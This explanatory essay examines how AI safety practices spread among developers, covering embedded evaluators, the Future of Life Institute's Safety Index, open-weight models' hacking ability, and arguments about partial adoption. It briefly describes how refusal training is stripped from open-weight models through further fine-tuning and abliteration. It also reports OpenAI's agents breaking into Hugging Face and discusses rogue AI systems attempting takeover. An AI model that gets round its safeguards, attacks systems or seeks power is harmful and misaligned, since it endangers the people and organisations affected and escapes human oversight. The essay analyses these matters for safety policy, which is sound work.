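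In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called on every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and wrote that "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now". Altman made a similar promise on 12 September. Mowshowitz describes Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's, while NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also connects it to public alarm about the Hugging Face attack.

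Anthropic announced the first results on 15 October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR's team had begun to receive employee-like access, and that the company was also working with the research group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. METR has six people at Anthropic, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

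OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, whom it names in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, the nonprofit Transluce, set out its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and research | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto a report |
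| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a study of its monitoring may follow | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control; six people for four months | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds other proof |
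| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work; six weeks from early December | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and will publish some lessons |

So far, OpenAI has deployed a much weaker version of the technique than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist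 for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The agreements do protect the evaluators in some ways. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, can publicly disclose which access requests OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the board that oversees the company. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

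Anthropic's arrangement goes further, but its redactions are a serious limit. METR could state its overall conclusions about the risk of AI speeding up AI research, but it could not publish most of the evidence it had found most informative. It could tell readers that Anthropic had removed this evidence, but they still have to trust METR on much of it.

METR has shown some willingness to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A more dependent evaluator might not have reported that finding.

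A month before the access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company, is too small, and has no power that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. METR's published disagreement answers only part of the first complaint. The third still stands because Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

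Anthropic deserves only part of the credit for the idea. METR had worked inside four companies' systems months before Amodei's essay, and researchers had long argued for testing models before the final version. Anthropic added a public promise that a direct competitor felt it had to answer. Signal has a small user base, and its protocol likewise reached Messenger mainly because WhatsApp had adopted it first. A group without a model can develop a practice, but it may need at least one large company to make the others follow.

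### Safe Superintelligence and LawZero

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024. The company said its first product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. By the end of 2025 it had raised about $3 billion without releasing a model or a product. Having no product protects its researchers from the pressure to please customers, but it also leaves other developers with nothing to adopt.

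LawZero is a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. It is working on a system that would judge how likely statements are to be true without pursuing goals of its own. Other developers could use it as a guard that estimates the probability that an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. At the launch this was a research plan, and no frontier company had said it would use the result.

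Neither organisation has had enough time to be judged a failure, but their slow start suggests that METR and Apollo didn't gain their influence by staying out of the market. Those two offered companies something useful for models that already existed.

### Did Anthropic's influence grow with its sales?

Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina (2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). That was 45% more than in the previous quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*) and 1,127% more than a year earlier (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026*), which implies revenue of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

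Anthropic's annualised revenue reached about $81 billion by the end of October 2026, up $10 billion from a month earlier, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). That increase was nearly twice the company's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2025. The article also reports that 11,900 customers were each paying over $100,000 a year.

Anthropic's models also rank among the strongest, alongside those of OpenAI and Google. Karnofsky said that many people already thought Anthropic's were the best in 2025. A rival that copies Anthropic today may be responding to its research, models, customers or lobbying. Because all of these have grown together, Anthropic has become a poor test of whether a developer can have influence without market share.

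Anthropic's record gives no clear sign that its influence rose with its sales. In 2023, OpenAI published a safety framework about three months after Anthropic did. In September 2026, Altman answered Amodei's promise within 12 days, and OpenAI signed its first agreements about two months later. That looks faster than in 2023, but the Hugging Face attack had put OpenAI under unusual pressure, and both companies had signed the White House accord by the end of September. Anthropic's Risk Reports suggest that its influence did not rise, because they have not spread as its first policy did, even though the company was far larger when it introduced them.

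A fairer comparison would use measures of similar cost from before and after Anthropic's growth, and would count the months until a rival deployed each one rather than until it promised to. Accounts from people inside rival companies, like Muffett's account of Messenger, would help even more.

If companies take up smaller groups' methods as readily as Anthropic's, sales probably matter less than Anthropic's leaders believe. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access. By then it should be easier to tell whether OpenAI is moving towards the access Altman promised or has settled for less.

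## How many AI developers adopt, and what partial adoption is worth

OpenAI may respond to Anthropic within weeks, but the two companies compete for the same staff and customers. A safety practice has to spread well beyond such close competitors to reach the whole industry. The broadest recent comparison of AI developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its July edition grades five American companies, three Chinese companies and the French company Mistral.

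### How the Index grades companies

The Institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six subjects. They drew on system cards, company policies, research papers, news reports, outside benchmarks and a survey sent to all nine companies. Seven experts on AI research and governance then graded the companies in the subjects closest to their own work, and each decided how to weight the indicators. The Institute averaged the experts' grades for each subject and then averaged the six subject grades. A C is worth 2 points and an A is worth 4.

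| Company | Overall grade and score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Overall grade in winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | D |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | D |
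| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | Not graded |

Eight of the companies also appeared in the previous edition. Since then, four of their grades have fallen and only Meta's has risen, whereas a race to the top should raise grades. The experts said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

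Small differences in score mean little because the experts' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how the experts weighed the evidence. The Institute also has its own views, and a company's grade for sharing information depends partly on whether it answered the Institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

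### Which practices have spread

The evidence behind the grades is more useful than the grades themselves for measuring adoption, because it can be turned into counts.

| Practice | Companies, out of nine | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a frontier safety framework | 5 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |
| Describes tests of its current model for dangerous abilities | 5 | The same five |
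| Reports testing by outsiders before release | 4 | The same five, except xAI |
| Publishes a detailed account of how its models should behave | 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Ran a controlled trial of whether its current model helps people do harm | 0 | None |
| Reports an independent review of its own safety tests | 0 | None |

Just over half of the companies publish tests for dangerous abilities, and fewer than half report using outside testers. GovAI's count of companies with frameworks is higher, at twelve, and includes some that the Index doesn't grade, such as Microsoft and Amazon.

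All five companies with frameworks are American. The other four are Chinese or French, and they are the four best known for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. With only nine companies, we can't tell whether nationality or openness matters more. Nationality could matter because American companies share a labour market and face new state laws, and openness could matter because a company that gives its models away has less control over how people use them and so less reason to write a policy about that use.

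A company's use of one technique may be a poor guide to its other practices. DeepSeek used Anthropic's constitutional AI approach to train DeepSeek-V3, but the Index found no framework, no tests for dangerous abilities in its current model and no outside testing.

Adoption looks even lower for AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. The press notice *Study: Only 4 of 30 Leading AI Agents Publish Agent-Specific Safety Documents* (2026) adds that only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had a published evaluation of the agent itself rather than the model inside it. In December, Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reported that another comparison had found large differences in how models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

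### Where the grades rest on companies' own statements

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also can't easily tell a company that does little safety work from one that does the work but doesn't disclose it. Only five companies answered the survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. The others may have lost marks for not answering.

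The grade for current harms depends least on companies' own accounts, because the experts could use outside benchmarks and public incident records. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both failed risk assessment but got a C- for current harms, ahead of Meta. Part of that gap comes from Meta's record on children's safety, but the gap also suggests that the Chinese companies' models behave better than their documentation implies.

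Outside testing can depend on the developer too. OpenAI told the Institute that outsiders finished their safety tests only after a period of broad use inside the company. It offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and must approve anything they publish about the period before release. Google DeepMind also pays its testers and has the final say over the summaries of their findings that it publishes. Both companies say payment doesn't depend on the results. The count of outside testing therefore includes arrangements much weaker than METR's access to Anthropic, which began after the Index had stopped collecting evidence.

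### Chinese developers

None of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework, and Z.ai told the Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. The companies do follow safety rules, but mostly different ones. Chinese regulations require developers to file details of their algorithms, pass a security assessment before launching a service and label generated content, with fines of up to 5% of turnover. According to the Index, no binding national rule yet covers risks such as help with weapons or loss of control over AI, though a draft standard in Shanghai lists several of them. The Stanford researcher Graham Webster similarly said in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that Chinese rules aim more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse.

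A Chinese company therefore has less reason to publish American-style voluntary promises. For this reason, the Institute gave its expert graders a guide to Chinese regulation, but they still concluded that waiting for government instructions was not an adequate plan for very advanced AI.

Z.ai has since gone beyond those instructions at least once. In August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the parameters of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This resembles the if-then rule in Anthropic's original policy, in which a dangerous ability triggers a delay, but it is not evidence that Z.ai copied Anthropic. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier, which gave any developer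 of a model like this reason to be nervous.

### How far open-weight models trail

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, in the summer of 2026. On 70 short tasks, the model did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap between open-weight and closed models had been six to ten months.

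In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. Epoch AI had reported in May that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months in general ability since January. These estimates come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap in hacking widened over the summer.

Measuring the gap in months can also hide a large difference on the hardest tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint American and British test of Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, on 41 flaws in browser software. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which was running code of its own choosing. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so about 20 times on average.

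### Why safeguards come off

A closed model runs on computers its developer controls, so the developer can filter, refuse or record any request, ban users, and repair weaknesses when someone finds them. Whoever downloads an open-weight model can run it without any filter, and the developer can't see what they do with it or take the copy back.

Developers build some safeguards into the model itself by training it to refuse dangerous requests. But this training only adjusts the model's parameters, and a user who has the parameters can adjust them again. AISI says such users can often reverse refusal training easily. One method is to train the model a little further on examples in which it complies. Another, called abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and suppresses it.

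Many misusers won't need to go to that trouble. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in safeguards intact. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. The Next Web reports that in tests by SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

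This limits which techniques safety-focused developers can spread. Constitutional Classifiers, Karnofsky's main example of a measure that rivals might copy, work only while the developer runs the model. Mistral has released a small open-weight filter that a business could attach to any model, but a criminal would leave it out. An open-weight developer has to act before release, by changing how it trains the model, delaying the release or keeping the model closed. AISI says measures in training, testing and access could reduce the risk, though none guarantees safety.

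### The weakest-developer argument

Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI, was pessimistic about partial adoption in the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*. For many risks, he said, "we're only as safe as the least safe model", because people with bad intentions will move to whichever one is most vulnerable. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, arguing that restricting one closed model achieves little if open-weight models are catching up. The Kimi K3 result a month later suggests that his conclusion was premature, at least for the most difficult attacks.

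How much partial adoption helps depends on how many providers a misuser can try. Suppose six developers offer equally capable models, and five of them block a request for help with a weapon. Someone who can try all six always gets help from the sixth, while someone who can use only one, equally likely to be any of the six, gets help about 17% of the time.

Real filters sometimes fail. If developer i gives the dangerous help with probability pᵢ, and the failures are independent, the chances of success are

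Can try all six: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₆)

Tied to one provider: (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₆) / 6

The next table assumes that a filter misses 4% of attempts, close to the rate Anthropic measured for automated jailbreaks in early 2025, and that a model without a filter always helps.

| Developers with a filter | Misuser who can try all six | Misuser tied to one provider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
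| 3 | 100% | 52% |
| 5 | 100% | 20% |
| 6 | 22% | 4% |

The first five filters do nothing to stop a misuser who can switch between developers, but the sixth cuts that person's chance of success by more than three-quarters. Every filter helps equally against a misuser tied to a single provider. In this example, each person gets one attempt per developer. An attacker who kept trying would do better, and a jailbreak that gets past one filter may well get past the others.

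In practice, the models are not equally capable, so partial adoption has some value even against a determined misuser. If the developer without a filter trails the other five by six months, their filters delay the misuser by about six months. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. The delay helps more when defenders can act quickly, for example when they have a list of software flaws to fix, than when preparation takes years.

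### Do optional safeguards help reckless developers?

A related argument is that safety research can make matters worse if nobody requires developers to use the safeguards it produces. Each new safeguard takes time and computing power, so careful developers who adopt it slow down, and reckless developers who ignore it build better models sooner. The reckless developers then attract more investment and use their models to speed up their own research, which widens their lead. On this view, a movement that produces many safeguards but few laws requiring them could leave the most powerful AI with the developer least inclined to use safeguards.

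The size of the effect depends on the safety tax. If a safeguard adds 1% to the computing power needed for everything a developer runs, a fixed supply still leaves 99% for useful work. If it adds 20%, roughly the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring, only 83% is left. Even a small difference could eventually matter if a lead compounds, but a developer can probably make up 1% in other ways.

So far, careful developers have not fallen behind in the way the argument predicts. The three companies with the highest grades in the Index also make the most capable models, and Anthropic, which ranked first, has grown extremely fast. This doesn't refute the argument, since rich companies can afford more safety work. The argument will be more worrying if safeguards become expensive just as AI starts doing most of the research. It is a reason to put more effort into enforcement while still looking for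 cheap measures.

### Karnofsky's case for a majority

Karnofsky thinks partial adoption can be enough. In 80,000 Hours' summary of his view, having "90% of resources on the side of good" has usually been sufficient to win in the past, and several responsible companies could use their own AI systems to detect and counter rogue ones.

He mainly means AI systems that try to take power, not people who want to use AI as a weapon. Such systems might find it hard to coordinate across companies, he said, but people would be in serious trouble if almost all of them were trying to take over, even for different reasons. Each developer that makes its systems trustworthy therefore reduces the number of systems that might attempt a takeover and adds some that could help guard against one. Trustworthy systems may also do safety research. Karnofsky suggests that even a few months with AI of roughly human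 ability could provide the equivalent of millions of years of one person's work, some of it on making later systems safe. If careful developers own most of the computing power, they can direct most of that work.

The argument has two weak points. First, a majority helps only if defence can keep up with attack. Having 90% of the world's laboratories on the defenders' side would not stop a small group from releasing a pathogen. Second, the majority has to actually be on the defenders' side. The Index gave no company more than a D+ for its preparations against AI that escapes human control. If the careful developers' methods don't work, or if they have all copied the same flawed method, that majority may not exist.

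### Which risks fit which argument

| Risk | Whose safeguards matter most | What a fifth adopter out of six adds |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons help for someone free to change models | Those of the least careful developer with a capable enough model | Delay, if the sixth developer is behind |
| Harmful advice to someone who uses a single chatbot | Those of that person's own provider | Protection for the fifth developer's customers |
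| A rogue AI system at one company | Those of the developers with most of the resources, if defence can keep up | More systems that can detect and resist it |
| A reckless company pulling far ahead | Those of the leader | Little, if the leader is the one that hasn't adopted |

Cyberattacks don't fit into any one row. Attackers can choose the least protected model, but defenders can use the best one they have and own most of the computers. Openness can also help defenders. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can later stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

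A test published in October supports Papadatos's point about speed. Epoch AI took Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users and gave them to GLM-5.3. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed a single click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai's two-week delay had given defenders a little more time, but by then anyone could download the model.
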